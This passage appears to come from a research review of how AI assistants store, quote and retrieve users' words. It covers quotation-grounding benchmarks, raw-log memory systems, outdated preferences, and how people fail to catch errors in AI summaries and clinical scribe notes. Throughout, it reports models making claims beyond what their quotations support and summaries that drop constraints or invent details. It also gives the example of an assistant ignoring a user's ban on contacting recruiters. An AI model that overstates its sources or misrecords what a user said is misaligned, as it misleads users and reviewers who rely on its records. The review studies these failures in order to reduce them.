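| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
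| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the models attached a matching quotation to at least 90% of their claims, so copying short passages from a supplied text is no longer difficult for most models. Claude Opus 5's quotations were exact 99.5% of the time, and the rest needed only normalisation. The three weakest models failed in different ways. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source, and about a third of those needed normalisation. GPT-4.1 mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer, but the researchers credited each citation only to the nearest claim before it. When they credited each citation to up to five claims, the share of claims with a citation rose from 49.6% to 86.3%.

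Claude Opus 5 gave quotations that matched the transcript for 98.0% of its claims, but these fully supported only 37.1%. The quotations were nearly always relevant, but they covered too little of what it had written. For example, it advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient, starting at 12 weeks, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start.

Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5's quotations didn't fully support, 347 contained additions like this. Another 40 were stronger than the quotation, as when "may consider" becomes "should". A model can therefore quote exactly and still claim more than the quotation supports, but readers can compare the claim with the original wording.

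Long sentences explain part of the problem. More than half of the claims that Claude Opus 5 supplied quotations for were at least 35 words long. The quotations fully supported 28.1% of these, compared with 59.3% of its claims under 25 words. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 72.1% of its long claims and 81.0% of its short ones, so it must also have chosen its quotations better. Memory entries are usually short, which should help, and a system can also limit each entry to one claim.

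The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash search the guideline sections that each model had read for the missing evidence. It found a passage for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 partly supported claims with additions. Counting these raised Opus 5's total to 85.1%, so most of the details its quotations didn't cover weren't invented. This total may be somewhat too high, because software confirmed that the new passages were in the guidelines, but DeepSeek both found them and judged whether they were sufficient.

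Prompting the models for a passage that supported every point in the claim recovered some of the loss without a search, raising Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Claude Opus 5 had scored 43.4% and 43.2% in two repeat runs with the original prompt, so its real gain may be closer to 11 points than 17. GPT-5.4's score also varied, from 75.6% to 81.3%, which makes its difference from GPT-5 mini too small to matter.

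The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the original judge's verdicts, and their agreement with it was 0.858 and 0.810 out of 1. But Grok 4.3 judged more strictly. Among claims with a matching quotation, it found 29.6% of Claude Opus 5's fully supported, compared with 37.8% under the original judge, and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's, compared with 76.9%. The gap between the two models remained large.

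The judge received only the question, the claim and the quotations, so it couldn't have detected that a model had cut off an exception in the surrounding text. A claim supported by the equivalent of "contact any recruiters" would have received full marks. The certified claim rate therefore measures how much a reader can confirm from the quotations alone, not whether they represent the guideline fairly.

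These results come from formal guidelines rather than user statements. A medical recommendation often combines a group of patients, a dose and a time from different passages, whereas the recruiter instruction fits in one sentence, so it may be easier to find a quotation that fully supports a claim about what a user said. But user statements are less explicit than guidelines because they rely on what came earlier in the conversation. The general pattern, that many claims pass a string search even though they go beyond their quotations, probably carries over better than the percentages.

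### Quotations from parents

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) tested models on material closer to user statements. Chen and Ou's system turns an interview between a parent and a teacher into an education plan for a child with special needs. For each of the parent's concerns, it extracts a quotation that should be in the parent's own words. The researchers counted a quotation as verbatim if it appeared in the transcript after standardising the characters and removing the spaces.

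| Source of the quotations | Verbatim | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotations | 17 of 17 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |
| Breeze-7B, before further training | 7 of 28 | 25.0% |
| Breeze-7B, after further training | 17 of 21 | 81.0% |

The figures come from only ten test interviews, which GPT-5.4 wrote in Traditional Chinese. They therefore show how models quote simulated conversations rather than real parents.

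The instructions asked for concerns in the parent's own words but didn't tell the models to copy exactly. That probably explains much of the difference between models. In the medical study, where the prompt asked for verbatim text, 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies differ in language and type of text, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 can copy accurately and tends to tidy people's words unless told not to. A developer who wants exact quotations should ask for them explicitly.

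Training on examples also improved Breeze-7B, a model small enough to run on a school's own computer. It went from 25.0% to 81.0% after training on 582 examples that followed the exact-quotation convention, and reached 87.5% when the researchers stopped forcing its output into a fixed format. On 55 further interviews without that constraint, 107 of its 120 quotations were verbatim, so a string search is still needed to catch the rest.

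Ignoring punctuation raised the share of quotations that matched the transcript to 59.4% for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but at least 13 of the 32 quotations for each model still differed in some other way. Ignoring punctuation is reasonable for speech, where the transcriber chooses it. A checker for chat should be stricter, because users choose the punctuation in their typed messages and it can change the meaning.

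The test also accepted a match anywhere in the transcript, including the teacher's turns. If the teacher had suggested that a child was anxious and the model quoted this as the parent's concern, the quotation would have counted as verbatim. Requiring a turn number with each quotation would let the software reject any that were attributed to the parent but came from the teacher's turns.

### Statements that no claim quotes

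Like the five-point scale for rating memory entries, quotation grounding misses omissions, because it tests only the claims a model makes. The percentages in the claim funnel are shares of the claims each model made. On the same 222 questions, the number of claims ranged from 345 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 724 for GLM-5.2.

Once every claim has a location in the transcript, software could also list the user's sentences that no claim quotes. If the only entry from turn 7 is about the new job, the list will contain "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to." Most sentences in a long conversation don't need a memory entry, so a model or a person would have to sort through the list, and could still discard the instruction by mistake. But judging a sentence on the list is easier than noticing that one is missing from memory.

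## Storing and retrieving the user's original words

Software can check a quotation only if the system still has the conversation it came from. Verbatim anchoring means keeping the user's exact words and returning to them, so that a summary is never the only record. The assistant can still write summaries and memory entries, but it also stores a raw log, an unaltered, turn-by-turn record of the conversation.

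### Two conversations with the same summary

The case for a raw log rests on a short argument, which Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, apply to agents that compact their history. Let H₁ and H₂ be two histories and C(H) the summary of a history H. Because a summary leaves things out, there can be pairs for which

H₁ ≠ H₂ but C(H₁) = C(H₂).

A model that has only the summary receives the same text in both cases, so it can't answer any question that depends on the difference.

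Suppose one user types, "I might look for a new job after the summer. Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to." Another types, "I might look for a new job after the summer. Contact any recruiters who look suitable." For both users, the system stores only "The user might look for a new job after the summer." In July the assistant finds a recruiter with a promising vacancy. If it writes to the recruiter with probability p, its error rate is p for the first user and 1 − p for the second. The two rates always add up to 1, so a more capable model working from the same note can lower one only by raising the other. To do better, the assistant has to ask the user or read the original message in the log.

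Some different conversations must end up with the same summary, because there are far fewer short texts than long ones. Most of the lost differences are harmless, such as whether the user said "thanks". But the system has to choose what to keep before it knows what the user will ask. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the write-before-query barrier. In the paper's example, a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", which doesn't help when the user asks whether a snack is safe.

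### Searching the raw turns

In the simplest design, the software divides the log into pieces, searches them when the user asks something, and places the best matches in the context window word for word. The search can look for shared words or compare embeddings to find text with a similar meaning. *MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) tested such searches on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. With a search for shared words alone, 59.2% of the answers were correct, and adding embeddings raised this to 66.6%.

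Their own system, which they released in November 2026, also returns the original turns but builds a better index. It works as follows:

1. A conventional grammar parser picks out the people, places, objects, activities and dates in each turn. No language model rewrites anything.
2. The software merges mentions that differ only in form, such as "rainbow sidewalks" and "the rainbow sidewalk". It keeps "husband" and "spouse" apart, because it couldn't undo that merger if a later question depended on the difference.
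3. It divides the conversation into episodes where the topic changes, and links each mention to every episode that contains it.
4. When a question arrives, the same parser picks out its mentions. The software looks for exact matches in the index, and then for mentions with similar meanings.
5. It ranks the episodes and gives the model the top five as raw dialogue, with speakers and times.

The ranking depends mainly on the score

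S(e) = Σ √log(N/nᵥ) · ωᵥ²,

where the sum covers the mentions v that link the question to episode e. N is the number of episodes, nᵥ is the number that contain v, and ωᵥ is 1 for an exact match and the degree of similarity for any other. Rare mentions therefore count for more. If "recruiter" occurs in 2 of 100 episodes and "job" in 25, an exact match on "recruiter" counts about 1.7 times as much as one on "job". A mention with a similarity of 0.5 counts a quarter as much as an exact match.

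A question about a CV contains neither word, so the system may find the June conversation only through a weak similarity between "CV" and "job". If it does, it also retrieves the ban on contacting recruiters, because the user typed both sentences in the same turn. If they were stored as separate memory entries, it could retrieve one without the other.

The system answered 75.9% of the questions correctly. EMem, the best tested rival that had a language model rewrite the conversation, reached 73.3%. The lead is real but could be small, since its uncertainty range runs from 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. LoCoMo's conversations are between two people, and Huang and colleagues describe using the system on assistant logs as an untested extension.

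### Searching summaries before the raw log

TierMem, which Zhu and colleagues presented in February 2026, is designed to avoid reading raw text for every question. It stores the conversation in unalterable pages of about 1,000 tokens each. When a page is full, a model writes short summaries of it, and the software links each summary to that page.

The system searches the summaries first. A small model called the sufficiency router then checks whether the retrieved summaries are enough to answer the question. If they are, the assistant answers from them. If not, the system opens the linked pages, and if those aren't enough either, it searches the rest of the log, for at most three rounds.

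To train the router, the researchers answered each practice question twice, once from the summaries and once from the raw log. The right decision was to stop at the summary if it was enough for a correct and complete answer, and to go back to the raw log if only the log gave one. The router first learned to imitate GPT-5's decisions where they were right. Further training rewarded correct answers and penalised unnecessary reading.

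The table compares the system with versions that used only summaries or only the raw log, on the same 1,540 LoCoMo questions.

| Design | Accuracy | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 0.755 | 260 | 1.2 |
| Summaries, then the raw log if needed | 0.851 | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Raw log only | 0.873 | 7,398 | 17.2 |

Zhu and colleagues report 54.1% fewer input tokens and 60.7% lower latency than with the raw log alone. The token figure leaves out the 584 tokens the router reads for each question, but the table includes them, which reduces the saving to 46%. The compromise worked less well on LongMemEval, where accuracy was 0.752 with the router and 0.808 with the raw log, and the token saving, including the router's tokens, was 33%. These scores aren't comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who used a different model to answer the questions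 and a different judge.

The links to source pages modestly improved accuracy, from 77.5% to 81.7%, on questions where the summaries weren't enough. Without the links, the system had to search the whole log for those questions.

A more basic limit is that the router's only input is the question and the summaries, so the argument about H₁ and H₂ applies to it as well. If two users have the same summary and ask the same question, the router has no basis for opening the log for one and not the other. It can be trained to recognize some vague summaries, but "The user might look for a new job after the summer" doesn't look vague when the request is for help with a CV. In the LoCoMo test, the router identified 71.7% of the questions that needed the raw log. That may be good enough for answering questions, but before an assistant writes to someone on the user's behalf, the software should open the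 log regardless of the router's output.

### Errors that remain with the original text

Even the version that always searched the raw log got about 196 of the 1,540 questions wrong. The version with the router got about 230 wrong, roughly half of them after it had gone back to the original pages.

The search may fail to find the right passage. Huang and colleagues could measure this because LoCoMo marks the episodes that contain the evidence for nearly every question. Their system placed a relevant episode among the top five for 83.7% of questions, so for about one in six the model received none. The model can also answer incorrectly when it has relevant text. The system answered only 75.9% of questions correctly, so for at least about 8% of questions the model must have received a relevant episode and still given a wrong answer.

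Both failures also affect instructions, and models in the CONPACT tests often broke an early constraint even with the whole conversation in their context window. With a log, a second search or a closer reading can still find the sentence, whereas a sentence that the summary omitted can't be recovered once the system deletes the original.

### Exact words that are no longer true

The main objection to verbatim anchoring is that people's circumstances and wishes change after their words are recorded. If the user says in October, "Go ahead and write to recruiters", the log contains both the earlier ban and the new permission, and a search for "recruiters" matches both.

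A search that ranks text by similarity can't account for which version of a fact is newer. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as a player's team. Two storage policies, one of which kept every old version, returned the same top result for every question. But when the statements had no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed between the policies by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another. The old versions further down the results evidently misled the models.

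In August 2026, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues reported in *TEPA* that outdated entries can make a program with memory perform worse than one without it. In their main test, a program had to choose a tool for each task, and partway through, the tool that had always worked stopped being the right one. After this reversal, the program succeeded in 30.9% of tasks without memory and 21.0% with an append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use and never marks any as replaced. In a similar test with users' preferences, the success rate after the reversal was 83.7% without memory and 13.8% with append-only memory.

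To explain when memory does harm, let ξ be the probability that the system retrieves an outdated entry, η the probability that the assistant then follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Append-only memory is worse than none if

ξη > b.

For example, if the system retrieves an outdated entry for 60% of questions and the assistant follows it half the time, outdated entries cause errors on 30% of questions. The memory is then harmful overall unless its correct entries help on more than 30%.

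In both tests, a fixed program, not a language model, acted on the retrieved entries. The results therefore show how much harm an outdated entry does when the assistant follows it, but not how often a model would follow it. Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with a live model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. It answered 58.3% of questions correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with a memory that replaced old facts, but they did not compare either result with having no memory.

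The stored entries were short records of what had worked or what the user preferred, not raw logs. They left out the surrounding conversation that would show a reader why a later statement replaced an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues' remedy, TEPA, also keeps the old entries, but it moves contradicted ones to an archive where an auditor can find them and ordinary searches can't. With TEPA, success after the reversal rose to 95.0% in the tool test and 87.2% in the preference test. Over the whole preference test, however, TEPA did no better than having no memory.

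Deleting old statements also causes problems. In *User as Code* (2026), storing facts without overwriting them raised the score on LoCoMo by 19 percentage points, while having a model rewrite its records after every session lowered it by 10. The best results came from keeping all the facts and periodically reorganising them into a structured profile. *HabitusMem* (2026) adds that overwriting hides whether the user replaced a preference or withdrew it. If the user says "Forget what I said about a new job", the system shouldn't record a wish to stay in the current job, because the user hasn't expressed that wish.

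An assistant can keep a user's outdated words without harm if it doesn't treat them as current. A system that stores only the latest version can't tell the user what they said before, and it can't restore the earlier version if it misunderstood the change.

### Changes that the user implies

Users often don't announce a change. If the user says in September, "I start at the new firm on Monday", the job search is probably over, even though the sentence doesn't refer to the June remark.

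In Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), nine models handled announced changes of preference almost perfectly but acted on only 2.2 to 13.3% of those that an event implied. People given the same questions got 93.3% right. The models scored below chance, so they were favouring a wrong answer, presumably the original preference, rather than guessing. Barlark reports that more time to reason didn't solve the problem, and that models whose reasoning correctly interpreted the event were no more likely to act on it.

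An AI writes Barlark's articles, and this one gives no example of a test question, so its figures are weaker evidence than the study's own report would be. But other work supports the same conclusion. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) reports that, on the STALE benchmark, models fail to change their behaviour when a later remark conflicts with an earlier one only by implication.

Searching raw logs may help an assistant keep its answers up to date. *MemDerive* (2026) tested how well systems updated their answers as the records behind them changed. Memory systems that store processed entries updated 82.4% of answers after explicit changes and 41.1% after implied ones. Searching the raw records gave 83.3% and 63.1%. The stored entries contained conclusions from older records, and the systems rarely revised a conclusion unless a new record contradicted it directly. With raw text, the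 model worked out the answer afresh. However, only 18 of the 106 changes were explicit, and the records contained data rather than conversation.

Assistants can also become too alert to implied changes. Barlark reports that presenting the test as an ordinary conversation improved accuracy by 52 percentage points, but that the models then began to override preferences users had stated outright. That would be dangerous with the recruiter instruction. A user who says "I've told my manager I'm leaving" may no longer have a reason for secrecy, but hasn't told the assistant to contact anyone. The words "until I tell you to" mean that the ban ends when the user says so. An assistant can reasonably become more cautious after an event, for instance by no longer suggesting vacancies, but it should ask before treating an event as permission.

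### Dates, validity periods and replacement links

Storing a date with each statement is the simplest protection against outdated text, because it shows which of two statements came later. But a later statement doesn't always replace an earlier one. "Keep it short today" leaves a general wish for detailed answers in place, and a user may mention an old preference without returning to it.

*When Context Changes* (2026) tested how models handle such mentions. A user changed a preferred learning style from visual material to reading, and later remarked that "visual" was no longer current. When this remark came closer to the question, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went from giving the old answer 14.8% of the time to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old answer. Clearly labeling an old statement as outdated is therefore enough for some models, but with weaker ones it's safer to keep the statement out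 of the context window.

A validity period allows software to do that. Each entry has a start time a and an end time b, and a search at time t returns it only if

a ≤ t < b.

The recruiter ban would start on 12 June 2026 with no end time, because the user tied its end to an event rather than a date. When the user gives the go-ahead on 3 October, the system sets the end to that day. Many statements include neither a date nor an event to mark their end. For example, the system would have to guess how long "I might look for a new job" remains true, and it should record any end date it chooses as its own inference.

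A replacement link connects the October permission to the June ban, so that an assistant that finds the old statement also finds the newer one. To create the link, the system has to recognise that both statements concern the same thing. Zhou and colleagues assign each statement x a key κ(x) for its subject and a value ν(x) for what it says about that subject. Two statements conflict if

κ(xᵢ) = κ(xⱼ) and ν(xᵢ) ≠ ν(xⱼ).

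That works for a favourite colour or a home address. It is harder if the user says in October, "You can email Priya at the agency." The assistant has to decide whether that lifts the ban for one recruiter or for all of them, and a key such as "contact with recruiters" would probably lift more of the ban than the user intended. Zhou and colleagues used fixed rules to produce the keys in their experiments, and they acknowledge that implied conflicts are much harder to handle.

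TEPA also retires an entry only after several contradictions, typically at least three, which makes sense when it is learning from trial and error. But a direct statement from the user, such as one lifting a ban, should take effect at once.

How soon a system deals with conflicting facts also matters. *MoM* (2026) compared several memory systems on long streams of changing facts. HippoRAG-v2, which leaves conflicts until a question arrives, gave outdated answers in 22 to 36% of cases on the longer streams. P-Mem, which keeps an old fact but lowers its priority as soon as a conflicting one arrives, did so in 4 to 7%.

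A link from a memory to its source helps only if the assistant follows it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines agents that inherit a memory whose source has since been replaced. The link still correctly shows where the memory came from, but an agent with a limited number of checks may never open the newer record. When a memory records a ban or a permission, the software can follow the link automatically before the assistant acts.

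None of these methods can record a change the user never mentioned, such as a private decision in August to stay put. When months have passed and the next step matters, the assistant has to ask whether anything has changed.

### What it costs to keep the log

Storage is cheap. A million tokens of English is roughly four megabytes of plain text, less than many photographs. The expense lies in reading the text again. If R is the text that the system retrieves and N its length in tokens, Chai and colleagues give the time this takes as

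T = T_retrieve + T_process(N),

and the model pays the second part every time, even for text it processed the day before. Their system, KVMEM, saves the model's cache and loads the relevant parts when needed. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Qwen3.8-27B completed 48.4% of tasks this way and 43.8% with compaction alone. The saved cache takes up far more space than the text, though, and a system that deletes a conversation would have to delete the cache as well.

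Rewriting conversations also takes time and computation. For the ten LoCoMo conversations, three rival systems that Huang and colleagues tested made, on average, between 309 and 6,081 language model calls to build their memories, and took between 16 and 47 minutes. MGMem built its index without any such calls. The index is also the same each time, whereas a language model may summarise the same conversation differently on every run.

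Retrieval misses do more harm when they involve side constraints. If a search misses an old fact, the user may get a poor answer but can ask again, whereas if it misses "Don't contact any recruiters until I tell you to", the assistant may send a message that nobody can take back. Standing instructions shouldn't depend on a search. An assistant could keep the user's exact instructions in its context window all the time and leave the rest of the conversation in the log. Twenty instructions of about 15 tokens each would take up 300 tokens, roughly half of what TierMem's router reads for every question.

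The privacy risk is harder to quantify. A raw log contains everything the user typed, including remarks about other people and details that a summary would have left out. Anyone who breaks into the system or obtains the log through a court gets the user's own words rather than a few notes. Retrieval adds to the risk when it returns more than the assistant needs. The recruiter instruction is about a dozen tokens long, but a system that returns whole pages of 1,000 tokens also brings in whatever else the user was discussing, and an assistant with access to email or the web could pass some of it on. Returning single turns reduces that risk, but the assistant may then lack the context it needs to understand them.

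A company could limit the exposure by keeping only the turns that its memory entries cite and deleting everything else after a few months. But the system would then choose which turns to keep before the user's later questions show which ones are needed. If no entry cites the turn about recruiters, the system would delete the ban along with everything else.

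## Whether people catch errors in a record of what was said

The raw log shows what a user said, but it helps only if someone suspects that the assistant's version is wrong. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users read and correct at least part of what the assistant remembers, so much of the checking is left to the user. Someone who opens these saved memories in October and reads "The user will look for a new job after the summer" usually has to compare that sentence with their own recollection of a remark they typed in June. The check fails if they have forgotten the remark or if reading the sentence changes what they remember.

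### Witnesses who read a wrong summary

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied how a wrong summary affects people's memory of an event they watched, rather than of something they said. They first checked how many errors AI summaries contain. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised each of two animated videos five times, producing 20 summaries. In both 25-second videos, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the prompt asked for a factual, neutral account without speculation, and that every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes.

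On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. In 60% of them, the model added something that wasn't in the video, such as extra vehicles. Two short clips and one prompt are too few to establish a general error rate, and a model summarising a typed conversation doesn't have to interpret video. But the missing collision resembles a lost side constraint, because a reader who hadn't seen the video couldn't tell from the text that anything was missing.

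The memory experiment used a single planted error. Adults in the United States watched a video with either a stop sign or a yield sign at a junction. After 24 to 48 hours, they read a summary adapted from AI-generated text, which the researchers had edited to name the right sign for some readers and the wrong one for others. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. Participants then had to choose between the two signs in a test on the original video. Khusainov's *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (2026), an article in Russian, gives these results for the 328 people in the main analysis.

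| Summary | Chose the right sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |
| Misleading, described as written by AI | 46.3% |
| Misleading, described as written by a person | 43.4% |

People who read the wrong summary had seen the video, but they did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Participants remembered the rest of the video well, answering 91.4% of the 11 other questions correctly on average. Knowing that an AI had written the summary made no significant difference, and neither did trust in AI or experience with chatbots.

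*First Impressions* (2026) offers a possible reason why such labels do little. Participants said they trusted reviews by other users more than AI summaries of those reviews. Yet the AI summary was the stronger influence on their judgement about twice as often as they ranked it as such. A notice that an AI wrote a memory entry may therefore make users sceptical without making them better at resisting its content.

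The gap of 38.8 percentage points overstates the harm from the wrong summary alone, because it also includes the help that other participants got from a correct one. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a memory changed, since someone who never noticed the sign could have taken the answer from the summary. This distinction hardly matters for human review, because the reader accepts the error in both cases.

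### Remembering one's own words

The result would apply to a user's own statement if the user remembered its wording about as poorly as the participants remembered the sign, and read a plausible wrong version before trying to recall the original. A memory page meets the condition about order because it shows the assistant's version first. It's less clear how well users remember their own wording. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026), an article on medical training, cites the generation effect, the finding that people tend to learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it. A ban on contacting recruiters also matters more to the person who typed it than a road sign in an animation does to a study participant.

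On the other hand, the user may be checking after four months rather than two days. The words that assistants most easily lose, such as "might" and "until I tell you to", are also small details, and a record can sound plausible with or without them. A user would probably notice an entry that says "Contact recruiters" but could easily accept one that says they will look for a new job when they had said they might. This is a guess based on the road-sign result, because Sim and colleagues tested only memory of a video.

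People are also poor at remembering who came up with an idea when an AI has helped them. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested 184 people a week after they had thought of ideas and developed them, with or without an AI. They correctly remembered an idea's source 92.4% of the time when they had worked without AI, 64.0% when they had used it only to develop the idea, and 37.7% when they had used it only to come up with the idea. They also overestimated their accuracy. Suppose an assistant suggested approaching three recruiters and the user then wrote notes about each of them. The user may later be unable to say whether the plan began as their own request, so they couldn't reliably reject an entry that says they requested the plan.

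### Accepting altered answers as one's own

Experiments on choice blindness come closer to the user's position, because they change something the participants chose or said. In the original experiment, as *Magic on the Menu* describes it, a researcher showed people two faces on cards and asked which they found more attractive, then used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected face and asked why they had chosen it. Many people gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases. It repeated the experiment in Singapore and found a rate of 16.9%.

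The effect also occurs with moral opinions, not just faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions that secretly reversed some of their answers. Moments later, 69% of participants failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked.

*Self-delivered misinformation* combined this method with research on eyewitness memory. The researchers altered three answers that each of 54 participants had marked on a scale, moving them by an average of 58% of the scale's length. Participants then discussed their answers and could correct any that seemed wrong. They corrected 61% of the 161 altered answers and accepted the rest. Only 28% of participants corrected all three. Most of those who made corrections didn't suspect the researchers, but thought they had misread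 the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. A user who finds a mistake in a memory entry may likewise blame their own phrasing and correct that entry without questioning the others.

How often people notice depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of the switches at the time, but the figure rose above 50% when detections reported afterwards were included. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, while others may have realised only when the questions made them suspicious. Younger children spoke up about half the time in most conditions. Making the choice more relevant to the participants made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that people will catch changes to a statement just because it concerns them.

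It's also uncertain how strong the effect is on a screen, where users would read a memory entry. *Magic on the Menu* remarks that the trick works better with a live experimenter, but the Singapore experiment used computers and found nearly the same detection rate as the original. That experiment also found that people noticed more switches when they had been surer of their choice, and after they had caught one switch. Users may therefore be more likely to notice an error in a firm order not to contact recruiters than in a passing remark about a new job. The effect on participants' preferences lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks, so accepting a wrong version once need not change what a user wants, though the assistant's record would stay wrong.

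All these participants had a reason to trust what the researcher gave back to them. A user who has agreed to look for mistakes should catch more of them, but the 39% is discouraging because those people had an explicit chance to correct their answers.

### Doctors who sign notes written by AI

Many doctors now review AI-written records of conversations. An ambient scribe, a program that listens to a consultation, drafts the medical note, and the doctor corrects and signs it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The scribe drafted 7,545 notes for 31 doctors, who assessed 356 of them.

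| Error | Share of notes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 18.0% | A discussion of home safety and assisted living |
| Invented | 11.5% | Advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave |
| Wrongly included or misattributed | 9.3% | A doctor's comment on a side effect, recorded as the patient's |

The last category combines misattributions with remarks that didn't belong in the note, so there is no separate rate for confusion over who spoke. Another draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. One changed an instruction to continue a medicine under a certain condition to "take for one month", much as an assistant might replace "until I tell you to" with a fixed date. The doctors judged that 19 of the notes (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

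These rates cover only the errors the doctors noticed. They assessed their own consultations, typically about four hours later, and the researchers didn't compare the notes with recordings. Doctors couldn't report an error if they had forgotten what the patient said, or if the draft had changed what they remembered.

The scribe's maker supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors changed 9.0% of the words in a typical note and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. An unedited note isn't evidence of careless review, because 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problem. But individual doctors changed anywhere from 1.9% to 69.3% of the words on average, which probably reflects their habits as well as the quality of the drafts.

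*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined doctors' edits to notes from 200 consultations. Doctors most often edited laboratory tests and other orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They also changed how certain a diagnosis sounded and replaced patients' expressions with medical terms. That may improve a medical record, but it moves the note further from the patient's words, so a note can pass expert review and still be a poor account of what the patient said. Users checking an assistant's record are in a better position because it reports their own words.

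Comparing notes with transcripts can reveal errors that a doctor relying on memory would miss. *One note in three* (2026) compared 565 notes from three commercial scribes with the transcripts and found omissions in 15.4% of the notes. In one consultation, the doctor mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the scribes recorded it as care the patient had received. The same error occurs when a conversation summary includes a permission the user gave but omits that the user later withdrew it.

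That audit used AI models to verify suspected errors, and two clinicians checked samples of the results. The same model, given the same evidence, confirmed between 9.3% and 79.0% of suspected errors depending on the review instructions. Error rates from different audits are therefore hard to compare, even for the same kind of product. The range also suggests that anyone asking a reviewer to check for errors should say what counts as one.

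Raka and colleagues point out that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review. They argue that published studies of ambient scribes establish neither, because most measure the time doctors save rather than the errors they catch. They propose giving trainees notes with planted errors and counting how many errors the trainees find. A developer could test memory pages the same way, by asking volunteers to review entries with known mistakes.

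Some errors are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors describe a scribe that turned the drug name nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A missing condition is harder to notice when the sentence still reads fluently. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical records in dentistry and other healthcare fields, warns that AI drafts read fluently but can omit or invent enough to change a patient's treatment. It also notes that a transcript has to be faithful to what was spoken, whereas writing a note from it requires judgement about what can safely be left out. A reviewer therefore has to check that judgement as well as the words.

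None of these figures should be applied to social workers' notes, where a relative's exact words, and which relative said them, may matter more than an order or a dose.

### Police reports and the duty to keep the first draft

Some police departments use AI to draft reports from body-camera footage. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details damaged people's memory of the incident and changed how they judged it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

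The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. Both largely reduced the damage, according to the published article, though the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes the protection as partial. These results are more encouraging for human review than those of the road-sign experiment, and they suggest that people checking a record should do more than read it. But the participants had only read about the incident, and the researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how many mistakes real AI-drafted reports contain or how many an officer would catch.

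California supplements the officer's review with records of how the report was made. A 2025 state law, SB 524, requires police departments to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the final report, according to a California Senate press release. An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by AI". Departments must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and the footage or audio behind the report, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Only the version the officer has reviewed counts as the officer's statement.

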